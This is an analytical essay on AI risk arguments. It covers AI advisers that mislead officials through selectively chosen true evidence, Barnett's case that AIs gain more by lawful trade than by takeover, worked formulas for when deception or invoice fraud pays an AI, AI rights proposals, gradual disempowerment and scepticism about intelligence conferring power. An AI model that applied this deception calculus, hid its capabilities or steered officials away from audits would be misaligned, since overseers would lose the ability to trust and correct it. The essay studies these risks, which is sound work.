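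The AI cannot get her above 60%. The beliefs she might hold after the inquiry, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each, have to average out to the belief she holds now. If she expected the result to make her more suspicious on average, she ought to be more suspicious already. Here she has a 60% chance of ending up at 50% and a 40% chance of ending up at zero:

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%

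If she dismissed aides 70% of the time and was at least 50% suspicious each time, her average suspicion would be at least 35%, which breaks the rule. The AI gets the most dismissals by leaving her barely convinced when she dismisses an aide and completely reassured when she doesn't.

This limit protects her only if she knows how the AI chose its evidence. Suppose that it looks into twenty things about the aide, such as unexplained absences and deleted messages, and reports three that look bad. Each has a 20% chance of looking bad if he is loyal and a 50% chance if he is disloyal, independently of the others. A naive official takes it that the AI looked into three things and all three looked bad. She works out the chance that he is disloyal as

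(0.3 × 0.5³) / (0.3 × 0.5³ + 0.7 × 0.2³) ≈ 87%

and dismisses him. But the AI could find three bad-looking facts about 79% of loyal aides and practically every disloyal one, so the correct figure is about 35%, and she should have kept him. Each of the three facts is true, but this time the AI has deceived her. Her beliefs no longer average out to 30% either, and she would dismiss 86 aides in 100.

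A second source helps even an official who isn't naive. Suppose she also asks a colleague who doesn't use the AI and who correctly identifies 80% of loyal aides and 80% of disloyal ones. When the check on private meetings incriminates an aide but the colleague vouches for him, she lowers the probability that he is disloyal from 50% to 20% and keeps him. She now dismisses only 30 aides in 100. The AI would have done better to stay silent, because she would have dismissed 38 on the colleague's word alone.

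The AI could adapt by designing an inquiry that raises her suspicion to 80% for a sixth of the aides and lowers it to 20% for the rest. She would then dismiss everyone in the first group, even those the colleague vouched for, and anyone in the second group the colleague accused. This is the best the AI can do against this colleague, and it results in 43 dismissals instead of 60.

| What the official goes by | Aides dismissed per 100 | Loyal aides among them |
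|---|---|---|
| Her first impression only | 0 | 0 |
| An inquiry that always finds the truth | 30 | 0 |
| The AI's check on private meetings | 60 | 30 |
| The colleague alone | 38 | 14 |
| The AI's check and the colleague | 30 | 6 |
| The AI's redesigned inquiry and the colleague | 43 | 17 |
| Three facts picked from twenty, taken at face value | 86 | 56 |

The colleague's opinion is useful only because he formed it independently. Suppose three colleagues, each right 80% of the time, all tell her the aide is disloyal. If they reached that view separately, she should be about 96% sure. If they all got it from one AI system that is right 80% of the time, she should be 63% sure. If the AI would have accused the aide whatever the facts were, she should still be 30% sure. The politician in Rushing's story hears the accusation from six other sources, all of which lead back to the same AI.

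### The comparison with human advisers

One commenter on the post asks why an AI adviser would be any worse than a human one. Human technical advisers are often biased too, exaggerating the threats in their own field or leaning one way politically. They have a fair amount of influence, but the commenter doesn't consider them extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived them. The commenter expects much the same from AI advisers unless they become superhuman at persuasion or decision-making, or events become so hard to follow that officials have to defer to AI advisers on almost everything.

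Politicians cope with biased advisers partly by discounting what they say. A defence minister who knows that her generals always ask for a third more troops than they need can take a quarter off the request. She can do this because she knows how generals are biased, and the finance ministry has advisers who are biased the other way. A bias that nobody has identified is harder to discount. The deputy minister whose AI pursues high ratings would have to guess that it was biased against auditors, which few people would expect of a briefing service.

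Rushing replies that misaligned human advisers have done limited damage because each struggled to influence many decision-makers, and because those decision-makers still did nearly all the thinking about whether the advice was true and what the adviser stood to gain. An AI could change both. Rushing imagines an AI that combines something like an executive assistant with a trusted expert, and that summarises documents and conversations for a politician and for the people around her. If she discounts the AI's advice and asks her chief of staff instead, she might hear the AI's opinion again from someone she trusts more.

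How much this matters depends on whether everyone has the same adviser. Copies of a model in different offices don't automatically share memories. Rushing accepts that this makes mass persuasion harder, though the copies could coordinate through shared documents, and therefore suggests that governments avoid huge shared memory banks. Pentagon staff can also choose among models from three companies. But copies of one model with the same goal might push decisions in the same direction without coordinating, as graduates of one economics department might give similar advice in different ministries.

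The commenter also asked for an example of a catastrophe that an AI could talk people into but human advisers could not. Rushing had no particular guess, but thought the harm could build up through many decisions that were not catastrophic individually, such as dismissing or ignoring the people who would have objected. The commenter expected AI developers to control what their systems say on the biggest questions, including whether the systems are misaligned. Rushing agreed that developers would try, but wasn't confident that they would succeed well enough.

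By the end of the exchange, the commenter accepted that officials would be strongly tempted to defer to systems as capable as those Rushing had in mind, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it. The distinction affects what counts as evidence. An experiment that measures how much one conversation with a chatbot changes a stranger's opinion can't measure trust that took years to build, so a modest result would be weak evidence against the trusted-adviser view.

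It also gives the AI less reason to deceive. Rushing notes that the blogger Dynomight reached a similar conclusion, partly on the grounds that such an adviser "could be totally honest and candid". If an official already follows nearly all of an AI's recommendations, the AI can get most of what it wants by recommending it. Lying would put that position at risk. If one exposed lie led every office to stop trusting the AI, it would lose its influence over thousands of decisions for the sake of one. The risk would be worth taking only for an exceptionally important decision, or for a lie that made later lies harder to catch, such as a false report that persuades the deputy minister to close the audit office.

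## The case that AI would gain influence lawfully, through work and trade

An adviser whom every office trusts has little reason to risk that trust by telling one lie. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues more broadly that most AIs, including those with goals no human shares, would get more by working, trading and obeying the law than by trying to seize power. He made the argument in a July 2024 comment on an essay by Carlsmith.

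### Barnett's argument against a violent takeover

Suppose an AI wants only paperclips, the stock example of an alien goal. Barnett suggests that it could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services, and spend the proceeds on a huge number of paperclips. To take over the world instead, it would have to fight, which would use up resources that could have gone into paperclips. It might also lose and be shut down. The plan could even leak while the AI was recruiting allies, and fail before the fight began.

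Some of the resistance would come from other AIs. Barnett doubts that a single AI will control everything, or that AIs will unite against humans merely because they all run on silicon. An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants postage stamps disagree with each other as much as either disagrees with people, and each would lose badly if the other conquered the world. If there were a war, Barnett expects that each side would be a coalition of humans and AIs.

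This argument doesn't assume that AIs will be weak, stupid or kind. Barnett allows that a takeover could be easy and still not be worthwhile. Its advantage over compromise can shrink as it gets easier, because opponents too weak to resist are usually also too weak to interfere with the AI's plans. Critics reply that even weak humans could threaten an AI indirectly by building another AI with different goals. They add that an AI planning to use the resources of the whole solar system might consider the resources lost in a war on Earth negligible.

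The usual argument for takeover assumes that agents with different values have a reason to conquer one another. Barnett also thinks that if this were always true, history would contain far more attempts at conquest. For example, most people on Earth don't share Barnett's values, but they have not violently disempowered him.

The same test gives a different result for deception. Companies that would never raise an army do mislead customers, regulators and voters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of the tobacco industry, which sold a legal product and used its money for decades to influence state policy and public attitudes. Fraud takes fewer resources and accomplices than war, and much manipulation is legal. An AI could therefore accept Barnett's whole argument about war and still lie to a ministry to win a contract.

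Barnett explicitly aimed the argument at violent or unlawful takeovers, and conceded in the discussion under *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that it did not address a lawful and peaceful one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, raised an extreme case in which AIs invent an ideology so infectious that people willingly starve to feed a growing robot economy. Barnett answered that most realistic cases would be much more ambiguous, and that nobody can reliably tell propaganda from good-faith persuasion in a speculative future.

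The argument also partly applies to fraud. An AI that defrauds people can lose its business or its existence, and societies tend to respond when a kind of cheating becomes common. For example, students used ChatGPT for their coursework because it worked, and schools can respond by having them do the work under supervision. But on this argument, an AI's honesty depends on how much it would gain from dishonesty, which varies a great deal between situations.

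### When deception pays

Let H be what the honest path is worth to an AI, S what a successful deception is worth, and F what it is left with if someone catches it. If the deception succeeds with probability p, it is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average. As long as S is greater than F, it pays when

p > (H − F) / (S − F)

Suppose successful deception is worth 100 to the AI (S) and failed deception is worth 0 (F). If honest work is worth 60, the AI should deceive only if it has a better than 60% chance of getting away with it. If honest work is worth 10, a chance of just over 10% is enough. The second AI has reason to accept worse odds because it has less to lose, and it need not be more skilful or less scrupulous than the first.

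The formula is a simplified version of a framework from Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. Carlsmith wrote it mainly for attempts to take over the world, but notes that it also covers milder kinds of power-seeking, including deceiving and manipulating people. The AI compares its best plan for gaining power with its best harmless alternative, and five things affect the choice:

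- how satisfied it would be with the harmless alternative (H in the formula)
- its *ambition*, or how much it values the power it would end up with
- its *inhibition*, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way (ambition and inhibition together determine S)
- its chance of success (p)
- how bad it would find failure (F)

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith applies this to an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but she would then have to move abroad under a false name, and she dislikes lying and stealing. Suppose she values her present life at 60, life on the run with the money at 100, and getting caught at 0. Attempting the theft is then worth 50 on average, which is less than her present life, so she doesn't try it. If she hated her job and valued her present life at 40, she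 would.

In Carlsmith's account, an AI that can plan makes this comparison only if it also cares about results far enough ahead for the power to be useful, and actually considers the dishonest option. An AI with ten minutes to finish a piece of code has no time to benefit from a conspiracy. An AI may also never consider the dishonest option, just as people going out for coffee don't normally consider taking over the world to get it.

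For an AI that does make the comparison, the threshold can move a long way:

| Situation | H | S | F | Deception pays if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work pays well | 60 | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Honest work pays badly | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Honest work pays well, and lying itself costs the AI 30 | 60 | 70 | −30 | 90% |
| The AI pads an invoice and risks a small fine | 60 | 62 | 50 | 83% |
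| The AI wants one paperclip and almost certainly has it | 99.9 | 100 | 0 | 99.9% |

An argument about war doesn't settle whether an AI would use smaller deceptions, such as padding the invoice. To make padding worthwhile, the AI would need a higher chance of success than the 60% in the first row, because it gains so little. But an AI with a 5% chance of conquering the world might have a 95% chance of getting a false item past a busy accounts department. It would then be rational for the AI to pad the invoice while still refusing to go to war.

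Deception becomes less attractive the more lies it takes to maintain. If each lie has a 95% chance of going undetected, and one discovery ruins everything, a plan that needs ten lies succeeds about 59.9% of the time. Suppose success is worth 100 and discovery leaves the AI with nothing. An AI whose honest work is worth 60 should then narrowly prefer honest work, but one whose honest work is worth 10 would expect to gain more from deception with a plan that needs up to 44 lies.

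The paperclip in the last row is adapted from an example in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith points out that this makes sense only if takeover has almost no downside. With even a 1% chance that the attempt would get the paperclip destroyed, the AI would do better not to try. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments rely heavily on AIs so powerful that they could take over easily and in many ways. Such an AI could ignore the consequences of failure, and if it was averse to lying, it could probably find a way to take over without doing anything it counted as lying. For weaker systems, Carlsmith thinks the answer depends much more on the details.

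One commenter was more pessimistic about H, expecting such AIs to share almost none of our values and therefore to place a value "very close to zero" on any harmless alternative people could offer. The commenter also expected that trying to make harmless plans the best option would instead produce plans that looked harmless but shifted power towards the AI. That would be a serious problem for Barnett's argument, because an AI in Bostrom's covert phase would also work hard, trade fairly and obey the law.

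### Giving AIs something to lose

People can change H, which is why some writers want AIs to have legal rights. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the most detailed case. Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. If a company finds that its AI's goals overlap only 40% with its own, it will want to replace that AI with one whose goals overlap 80%. The AI therefore has a reason to hide its goals.

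Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side can either attack or ignore the other. Attacking means permanently disempowering the other side, which for humans includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them. Ignoring means pursuing one's own affairs. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. The model depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values.

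| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring the humans. The AIs should attack in either case, and so should the humans, so each side gets 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

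Threatening AIs with punishment does not help much, because an AI that already expects its owner to switch it off has little to fear. In the deception formula, H and F are both 0, so any chance of success makes deception worthwhile. Promising not to switch AIs off would not help much either. Salib and Goldstein doubt that humans could make the promise credible as AIs grew more capable, and the promise would only move value between humans and AIs.

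Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. A human could then offer an AI some computing power for its own projects in return for a cancer drug, and both would gain. The two sides could not rely on a peace treaty, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But if many small deals eventually raised each side's payoff from peace from, say, 3,000 to 5,500, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner.

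Each side would still do better to attack if the other attacked, so each would need some assurance that the other wouldn't. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights for AIs could provide part of that assurance by showing that humans intended to cooperate.

AIs might trade with people even after surpassing them at everything. Suppose an AI can spend an hour on research worth $1,000 or on server maintenance worth $50, and a technician does $30 worth of maintenance an hour for a wage of $25. The AI is better at maintenance, but it earns more by hiring the technician and doing research. Salib and Goldstein accept that this incentive to trade disappears if AIs run short of something humans also need to live, such as energy, or become so powerful that they would lose almost nothing in a war with humans.

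Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, applies the idea to deception, arguing that an AI with legal freedoms would have less reason to hide its goals because it could pursue them openly. *Beyond Control*, another essay in favour of AI rights, adds that property gives an AI assets to lose, whereas fines can't deter an agent that owns nothing. The ministry could apply a small version of this to its briefing system. If the ministry replaces the system for admitting eleven mistakes, the system has a strong reason to want the audit office closed. If the ministry penalised it lightly for admitted mistakes and heavily for concealed ones, the system might report its mistakes itself.

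Rights could also make dishonesty more profitable, because an AI with a bank account can keep stolen money as well as wages. When F is 0, the threshold is H divided by S, so rights discourage deception only if they raise the value of honesty by a larger factor than they raise the value of a successful fraud. Suppose rights raise H from 10 to 60. If S stays at 100, the threshold rises from 10% to 60%. If S triples to 300, the threshold rises only to 20%. If S rises above 600, the threshold falls below 10%, and the AI has more reason to deceive than it had before.

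A critic of Barnett raises a similar objection. An AI that wants paperclips can get more of them if it owns property, but it might get more still if it can also secretly release a pandemic, perhaps because its human business partners are slowing it down. The two sides could in theory agree on something less destructive, but the AI would have to reveal what it could do and demand payment for not doing it. That is extortion, and the AI may be able to release the pandemic only if nobody suspects it.

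Salib and Goldstein recognise that AIs could use their wealth to buy weapons or political influence. They propose that the law stop recognising the contracts and property of AIs that use their resources to become more dangerous to people. They also warn against letting AIs copy themselves without oversight, because copies that coordinate easily could undermine the arrangement. Both safeguards depend on the authorities knowing what AIs are doing, which an AI that planned to break the rules would try to hide.

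### Whether the bargain would last

An AI that is better off trading today might not expect that to last. One reply to Barnett is that a misaligned AI's advantage could be brief, since people would soon have newer, better-aligned AIs. If honest work is worth 60 to an AI over ten years, but it expects to be replaced after one, honesty is worth only about 6. On the figures used above, deception would then be the better choice whenever its chance of success was above about 6%. Legal rights would help such an AI only if they continued after it was replaced, for example by letting it keep its savings.

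Governments might also take the savings. If AIs came to own more than 95% of all capital within a few years and had no vote, a critic argues, governments would be strongly tempted to tax or seize it. Lawful wealth would therefore give an AI that foresaw this a reason to seek political influence before governments acted. It could lobby openly, as companies do, or hide its assets and bribe legislators. Giving AIs the vote would reduce the risk of expropriation, but one person, one vote works badly when voters can copy themselves.

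In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein explains why such bargains break down, using a model that political scientists apply to wars between states. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of everything and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could then expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer any split that gave each more than 40%. Rational enemies therefore need some further reason to fight. Goldstein thinks humans and AIs would have several, including disagreement about who would win, since AI capabilities are hard to measure.

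Growth in AI power is probably the hardest of these to deal with. Suppose everyone expects the AIs' chance of winning a war to rise from 50% to 90% by next year. The AIs could then expect 72% from a war and would accept no less in a deal. That would leave humans with at most 28%, less than the 40% they could expect from fighting now. The AIs could promise to keep to today's terms, but nobody could enforce the promise. An AI that preferred peace would therefore have a reason to hide how quickly it was improving, because humans might attack if they knew.

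Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, and giving AIs a place in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a state of their own. A cap would deal with this problem most directly, but it would require AI companies to stop making their systems more capable, which is what they compete to do.

Critics also ask who would enforce the law. Throughout history, people with weapons have taken property from people without them, so AIs with great wealth might want weapons too. Defenders of Barnett's position answer that AIs would have their own reasons to protect the weak. Each AI will become obsolete, so it has an interest in a rule against robbing the obsolete, much as workers who expect to grow old want pensions.

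The critic with the pandemic example doubts that this would be enough. Most people never seriously consider stealing, whether or not they would gain from it, and they look down on those who do. Courts and police forces stay fairly honest because nearly everyone in them is like this. If AIs instead calculated each time whether dishonesty would benefit them, their society would have to worry about whether each judge and guard would stay honest. The defenders reply that people adopted property and contracts because they worked, not out of instinct, and that AIs in a similar position would have similar reasons to adopt them.

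Both could be right. An AI has good reasons to support property law in general and to keep its contracts while others are watching, but these don't give it much reason to obey a rule that it could break once, secretly, for a large gain. Barnett's case is therefore much stronger against open conquest than against well-hidden fraud. It also assumes that AIs will get wages and rights, which they may not.

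### Losing control without being lied to

Even if the bargain holds and every AI is honest, people could still lose control. Barnett's January 2025 essay *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses the term "peaceful human disempowerment" for a future in which humans lose much of their share of the world's wealth, prestige and decision-making authority without any catastrophe. Barnett's definition excludes cases where AIs turn hostile or strip people of all their rights.

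Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of how this could happen, and they expect it to end much worse. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need people. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, who can strike, work slowly or refuse an order. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and paid most of the tax, every state could become somewhat like these oil states.

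A deputy minister might first use an AI for drafting. Once its drafts are reliably good, she might let it recommend decisions, and then let it settle routine cases by itself because another ministry does so and has cleared its backlog. If she handed over a tenth of her remaining decisions every year, she would be making about 35% of her original decisions after ten years and 12% after twenty. She might have good reasons for every step, and all of this could happen without the AI telling her anything false or even aiming to take on the work.

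Firms and governments would find it hard to refuse to take part. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't, and governments would worry about falling behind other governments. Kulveit and colleagues add that when people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to resist losing it in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying against limits on AI. If the state supports the displaced workers with benefits, they come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but make few of the decisions. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

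Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans can gradually lose influence even while each AI successfully does what it has been asked to do. For example, a company's AI can loyally advise it to automate, and a rival's AI can loyally advise the same, though both owners might prefer that neither company automated. Better advice doesn't remove the competition between them, although AIs might help the two companies negotiate a limit. Owners could also tell honest, obedient AIs to protect human control, and people who kept their capital and had AIs as good as anyone else's might keep their influence. This protection depends on how widely people own capital, since someone with no savings and no job has few resources for putting an AI to work.

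The process might also stop partway. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Voters who lost their jobs might interrupt it while they still had the power to do so. This is more likely if the losses come early and all at once than if prosperity conceals them, as Kulveit and colleagues fear it could.

So honesty is not enough for safety, and neither is testing AI systems one at a time for hidden goals. An inspector could examine every system in the ministry, find no deception or hidden goals, and still miss that no human there could do the job any more. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, and concludes that much of the effort to manage it would have to go into how society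 adopts AI and whether people's needs are met.

Honest AIs would still make the problem easier to notice. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions, and much of that information would probably have to come from the AI systems themselves. If the deputy minister asked an honest AI how often she had overruled it, it might tell her three times in the last four hundred cases. She could then take some of the work back, if the ministry still employed people who knew how to do it.

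## The case that intelligence does not buy social power

The manipulator, the trusted adviser and the honest trader would use different methods, but each would gain influence by being more capable than the people around it. Sceptics doubt that such capability brings much influence. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out their argument in detail. Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, still considers existential risk ("x-risk") from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

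### A genius in the Stone Age

Grace compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do more because he can use what generations of other people discovered and built, and can deal with strangers through banks and the internet. Barak and Edelman make the same point in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. Newton and Archimedes were both geniuses, but Newton achieved more because he lived later and had more to build on.

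On this view, an AI as clever as one human would achieve almost nothing by itself. An AI twice as clever as anyone alive would not have technology twice as good. It could only buy a larger share of the technology that everyone else can buy. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace thinks people who expect a slightly superhuman AI to gain power through its own inventions are confusing what a person can do with what a society can do.

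An AI can learn much of what society knows by reading the internet. Customs are harder to learn that way, and so is the know-how built into a factory, which even the owner couldn't explain. But an AI could probably learn these too if people let it work where they do.

### What society lets an AI do

**Affordances** are the rights, positions, access and resources that society grants an agent. Two equally clever people can differ greatly in power if one is a deputy minister and the other is a refugee who cannot legally work. Grace argues that an AI's power would also depend on its affordances, and that people may choose to grant it few.

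Grace expects AI systems to sell their work rather than hoard it, just as households sell their labour rather than trying to build a private civilisation. But the money would probably go to their owners, because an AI doesn't need wages to make it work. If the deputy minister's briefing system saves the ministry ten million a year, the ministry and the software company share the gain and the system gets nothing, unless the law gives AIs property rights. Grace mentions one exception, which is that an AI that writes advertisements might write ones that sell the product and also slightly further its own goals. For a briefing system, this exception matters more than wages, because the deputy minister reads its work every day before making decisions.

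Distrust could also hold AI systems back. Suppose an AI does work worth 100 to an employer, and a person with ordinary software does work worth 90. If there is a 5% chance that the AI has goals that would cost the employer 300, hiring it is worth only

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 300 = 80

and the employer should choose the person, although nineteen such AIs out of twenty would have done the job better. At a 2% chance, the AI is worth 92 and gets the job. Distrust therefore matters most when the AI's advantage is small.

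Grace thinks an AI's advantage may well be small, because it would compete with people who have AI tools of their own. Someone brilliant at mental arithmetic has an edge in the supermarket, but not when choosing a mortgage, because anyone can use a calculator for that. Similarly, an AI that pursues goals might do little better at large, slow tasks than a person with good software. Grace expects it to keep a substantial advantage in quick tasks, including rapid interaction with humans. The point about tools is therefore less reassuring for persuasion than for most other work, because a negotiator can't consult a program before every sentence.

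Governments have been less wary than the argument from distrust suggests, although the US Senate has been more cautious than the Pentagon. Also, withholding affordances would protect people from an AI only as long as it couldn't persuade them to grant those affordances. Grace imagines a future in which AIs have no property, votes or wages but speak so movingly that people might hand them power, believing them to be an oppressed minority. In this scenario, people don't do so mainly because everyone knows the AIs are psychopaths with pointless goals.

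### How much better could persuasion get?

Some tasks leave little *headroom*, or room to improve on the best human performance. No machine can beat a competent person at tic-tac-toe, and Grace guesses that forks are already 95% as good as forks can be. Hard tasks can lack headroom too. Weather is chaotic, so even a far more intelligent forecaster probably couldn't predict it much further ahead than people do.

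If human behavior is as hard to predict as the weather, elaborate plans to manipulate people would soon go wrong. Barak and Edelman think this limits how much an AI could gain from long-term strategy. Suppose small errors in a political forecast double every week. Halving the initial error would then let a forecaster predict one week further ahead. Cutting it to a thousandth would add only about ten weeks, and cutting it to a millionth about twenty. A plan that depended on what a minister would do in three years would still be mostly guesswork.

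But manipulation doesn't always require predicting events far ahead. An AI talking to the deputy minister would see her reaction within seconds and could change its approach. Unpredictability is therefore a much stronger objection to a forty-step scheme than to an AI that flatters someone and adjusts to her response.

Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about social manipulation. They say that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone knows how little an advantage in intelligence helps. But the owner still decides where the dog lives, what it eats and whether it has puppies, and could probably get the bone by offering some chicken.

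Even if an AI became much better at persuasion, people might become better at resisting it. Grace imagines "much better ads" soon meeting "much better immune responses", and extremely skilled virtual prosecutors facing equally skilled virtual defence lawyers, leaving verdicts unchanged.

Grace recognises that headroom works differently in contests. A fork that is 1% better is worth about 1% more, but a candidate who is 1% better can win the whole election. If a million voters are evenly split and one side's AI persuades one in 200 opposing voters to switch, that side wins by 5,000 votes. The winner still gets only one office, so Grace says contests have little headroom in this sense. That would reassure only someone worried about how much power exists in total, rather than who holds it.

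AI systems already outdo professionals at persuasion in short laboratory conversations, so the best human persuaders are evidently not at the limit. How much this advantage matters depends on how quickly opponents can match it. Suppose a deputy minister is deciding whether to close the audit office. She gets one page from her AI and another from the auditors, and follows whichever is more convincing. A slightly better page from the AI is enough to close the office, and the auditors lose their jobs before they can learn to write better pages, even if that would take only a year.

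### Clever politicians and clever managers

If intelligence brought power, clever people should have more of it. Grace cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ, which is a useful advantage but far from domination. Elected representatives seem to be somewhat cleverer than average. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

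Sweden has much better data. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked election records to the tests that the Swedish army gave nearly all young men. The army scored cognitive ability from 1 to 9, and the average was 5.1. Psychologists also interviewed the men who did reasonably well and scored their leadership, based on traits such as social maturity and emotional stability. Across elections from 1991 to 2010, mayors averaged 6.4 on the cognitive test and members of parliament 6.7. That puts the average MP 0.84 standard deviations above the population average, or higher than about 80% of Swedish men.

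Other professions score higher still. These are the averages for 2011, when the politicians' scores were slightly lower:

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
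| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman take this as evidence that intelligence matters less in jobs that involve long-term decisions affecting many people. But the table shows who ends up in each job, not how well they would do in a different job. Medicine attracts people who did well at school, and many of them may never have wanted to run for office.

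Within politics, cleverer candidates do get further. Average cognitive scores rise from 5.6 for candidates who lost council elections to 6.0 for councillors, and are higher still for mayors and MPs. Coming from better-off families does not fully explain this, because the gap between councillors and their own siblings is 70% as large as the gap between councillors and the population.

A modest gap between averages can also mean a large difference in odds. If MPs' scores follow a bell curve as wide as everyone else's, a man two standard deviations above average is about five times as likely to be an MP as an average man (e^(0.84 × 2) ≈ 5.4). But parliament has 349 seats for roughly seven million adults, so almost none of the men who score this high become MPs.

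Too much intelligence may even be a handicap. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested a theory that Simonton had published in 1985. It assumes that people can follow a cleverer leader only if the gap is no more than one standard deviation, and that anyone cleverer than the leader is a potential critic. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which the leader exceeds the group's average, and Φ(z) the share of the group below the leader. The share who can follow the leader, minus the share who might criticise, is then

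[Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

This is largest when z = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.2, which is 18 IQ points above the group's average. In a group with an average IQ of 106, the ideal leader would have an IQ of 124. About 31% of the group could follow such a leader, and 12% would be cleverer. Only about 2% could follow a leader with an IQ of 151.

Antonakis and colleagues collected ratings of 379 middle managers from their subordinates, colleagues and bosses, and had IQ scores for 171 of them. Ratings for good leadership peaked at an IQ of about 120 and were falling by the time IQ reached 128. The fall is less certain than the rise, because only about ten of the 171 managers scored 128 or above if their scores followed a bell curve, and because the type of curve the researchers fitted has to fall as steeply as it rises.

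The study also measured people's opinions of their managers rather than what the managers achieved. Antonakis told the University of Lausanne that a very high IQ would be less of a problem in a strategic role, where people judge a leader mainly by results.

The theory may not apply to an AI, because it assumes that clever leaders don't simplify what they say. A leader who did might seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. An AI can explain the same policy to a professor and a schoolchild in separate conversations, without either hearing what it told the other. Antonakis and colleagues accept that if leaders could make themselves clear to everyone without putting anyone off, more intelligence would always help, though each increase would help less than the last.

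### Elephants, mice and machines

Grace uses chess to dispute the usual objection to evidence like this, that humans are too alike for comparisons between them to reveal much about something far more intelligent. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Grace roughly estimates the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random at 400 to 2,800 points. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997.

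So the range of human skill is wide, at least in chess, but there can still be a lot of room above it. Computers kept improving after 1997, and according to Barak and Edelman the best players can no longer compete meaningfully with software running on an ordinary laptop.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, also questions the comparison between species in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom attributes humanity's power to a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis objects that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be to people what people are to mice. Davis asks what would follow if the relation were more like that of elephants to mice, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule them.

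The example shows that a bigger brain need not bring more power. It is weaker evidence about intelligence because, as Davis says, nobody has a useful way to measure intelligence across animals. Elephants may not be much cleverer than mice in any way that would help them gain power. Humans are much cleverer than both in ways that do help, and in many places elephants survive only because people protect them.

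*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the AI risk researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that machines could have advantages no animal has. They might think much faster, copy themselves and share memories. Evolution would have had trouble producing any of these abilities, so their absence in nature is little evidence that machines couldn't have them.

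Davis argued that speed only saves time, since a slow machine can do whatever a fast one does if people are willing to wait. MIRI replies that saving time is the danger. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. It might still have to wait for experiments, as MIRI acknowledges, and it would certainly have to wait for people. The deputy minister would answer its questions no faster, but if she paused for two seconds, the machine would have the equivalent of 23 days to plan its next sentence. Whether that helped would depend on how much it knew about her, because more thinking can't replace facts it doesn't have.

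Davis adds that a master manipulator would have to understand what people consider moral, since seeming amoral would put it at a great disadvantage. Davis therefore sees no great technical difficulty in making the machine follow the morality it understands. MIRI replies that a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them, and that an AI could do the same.

### Many copies of one persuader

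Grace compares an AI with a single person, but an AI can run as many copies as its owners have computers for. The copies don't sleep, and each can draw on more reading than anyone could do in a lifetime. A politician who met a hundred new people every day for thirty years would meet about 1.1 million. A million copies could talk to almost that many people at once, and keep notes on every conversation. If power comes from being part of a large society, a million copies could be something like a society themselves.

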